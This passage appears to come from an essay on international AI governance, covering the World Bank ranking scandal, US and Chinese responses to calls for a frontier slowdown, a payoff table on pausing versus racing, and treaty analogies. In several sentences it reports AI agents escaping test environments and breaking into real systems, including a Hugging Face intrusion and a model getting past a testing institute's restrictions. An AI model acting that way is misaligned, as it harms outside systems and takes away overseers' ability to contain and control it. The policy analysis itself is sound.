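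Governments that care about a ranking have a reason to press the people who compile it. In 2017, a draft of the World Bank's next Doing Business report ranked China 85th. Staff then changed some of the data, and the published report ranked China 78th, the same as the year before. At the time, the Bank was asking its member countries, including China, for more capital. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the Bank, reported in September 2021 that senior leaders had pressured the staff. It also found improper changes to Saudi Arabia's data in a later edition. The Bank ended the report that month. WilmerHale's account of the China changes implicated Kristalina Georgieva, who was the Bank's chief executive in 2017 and later became head of the International Monetary Fund. She rejected the findings and kept her job at the Fund.

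The World Internet Conference's assessment of readiness for AI has no overall ranking, so governments have less reason to manipulate it, but probably also less reason to improve.

The monitors and the ranking worked under favourable conditions. A city that cleans its air gets most of the benefit itself, and a country that makes it easier to start a company may attract investment whatever its neighbours do. Neither government has to trust a rival. These cases are good evidence that publishing a number can embarrass or tempt a government into doing something that is useful to it anyway, but poor evidence that it can get a government to give something up for the common good.

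### Two readings of a call to slow down

In September 2026, Chinese officials and American executives described a similar danger but drew different conclusions. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's cyberspace regulator, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape from test environments and attack real systems, according to the Singaporean broadcaster Channel NewsAsia. OpenAI's agents had done this to Hugging Face in July. Preventing loss of control had been a principle of China's safety framework since 2025, and a commentary on the regulator's website said this meant guarding against risks to human survival.

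By the middle of the month, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had called for moderating the pace of frontier development. Chinese state media treated these calls as a manoeuvre. China Daily called them a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and compared them to a club that had drafted its rules before announcing the guest list. Global Times described Anthropic's proposal as an attempt to hold China back with technological barriers and a monopoly on regulation. The Foreign Ministry's spokesman was milder, warning against "fearmongering" and confrontation. Rao contrasted these responses with an essay by the minister of state security, published the same weekend, which warned that AI threatened China's stability.

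Beijing could accept the danger and still hold its position. If everyone slows down, the leader stays ahead, and the companies that proposed the slowdown compete with Chinese ones. Amodei had also argued publicly for strict limits on chip sales to China. Because the leading American models are closed, Chinese officials would find it hard to check whether American companies had slowed down. They also think they can manage the risk another way, through duties on developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. China is counting on AI for economic growth, so a pause would be expensive.

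The American government had not adopted the companies' proposal either, and Trump opposed international restrictions on AI. Washington's suspicions are similar to Beijing's. China is close enough to catch up, so the United States could lose its lead if American companies paused. American inspectors have no right to enter a Chinese data centre, and a promise to slow down would be easy to break in secret. An official with these worries can accept everything in a report about loss of control and still oppose a pause.

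Self-serving bias may explain why the two governments disagree about a slowdown, since each could find support for its view in the month's events. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, to investigate the July break-in after more restricted American models proved less useful, which supports the Chinese case for openness. In August another open Chinese model, Kimi K3, got past the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, which supports the American worry that such models are hard to contain. But the governments could also disagree without bias, because both may have understood their interests correctly. In the lawsuit experiment, a quick settlement usually left both people better off, while a slowdown might leave one country worse off.

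The editorials may also make Beijing look more hostile than it was. Less than two weeks later, the two presidents agreed to hold the AI dialogue. China has also shown it will delay products when its own officials think the rules aren't ready. In 2023, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the regulator finished its rules for generative AI. That delay was easier to accept than an international slowdown would be, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China and the government controlled when the delay ended.

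### When a state can gain by defecting

States find it hard to agree on a pause because each may gain by continuing alone, but shared facts can still affect that choice. Suppose two states each decide whether to pause or race. A lead in AI adds 20 to the leading state's result and subtracts 20 from the other's. A disaster subtracts 100 from each. The table gives one state's average result under two estimates of the risk.

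| What the two states do | Low risk: 5% if one races, 10% if both do | High risk: 25% if one races, 40% if both do |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| Only this state races | 20 − 5 = 15 | 20 − 25 = −5 |
| Only the other state races | −20 − 5 = −25 | −20 − 25 = −45 |
| Both race | −10 | −40 |

Under the low estimate, each state does better to race whatever the other does, so they face a prisoners' dilemma. Under the high estimate, each does better to match the other's choice to pause or race. This is a coordination game, and both can keep to a pause as long as each can see that the other is doing so.

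An agreed assessment could therefore make a pause possible between rivals who share no values, but only if it shows that racing is dangerous enough to outweigh the value of the lead. In this example, the risk from a single racer has to be above 20%. If the assessment gave a range of 5% to 25%, each government could choose the estimate that suited its existing policy. A government that valued the lead at 50 instead of 20 would keep racing even at the high estimate.

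Other AI problems are easier because nobody gains much by refusing to cooperate. If an American company's agent accidentally gets into a Chinese power grid, neither government benefits when Beijing mistakes it for an attack. A common definition of an incident, a standard message and a list of contacts may be enough to prevent that mistake. Better shared tests also help a government find faults in its own country's models, whether or not its rival uses them. Governments also have their own reasons to keep dangerous tools away from criminals.

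Each government wants to hear about the other's AI accidents early but may prefer to hide its own, as with disease outbreaks. A common definition of an accident helps governments learn of each other's failures, but it does little to reduce the incentive to hide them.

When countries gain by not cooperating, governments can change the incentives. Barrett and Dannenberg give two examples. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricted trade in the harmful chemicals with countries that had not joined. A country that refused to join could lose more from the trade restrictions than it saved by continuing to pollute. MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, set technical standards for oil tankers. Ports could turn away ships that did not comply, so the standards became more valuable as more countries adopted them.

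Something like the tanker standards might work for testing AI models. If the largest markets admitted only models with a test report in a common format, developers in both countries would want the report so they could sell abroad. This requirement would do much less to enforce a pause in training, because a company can train a model in private for months before it needs customers.
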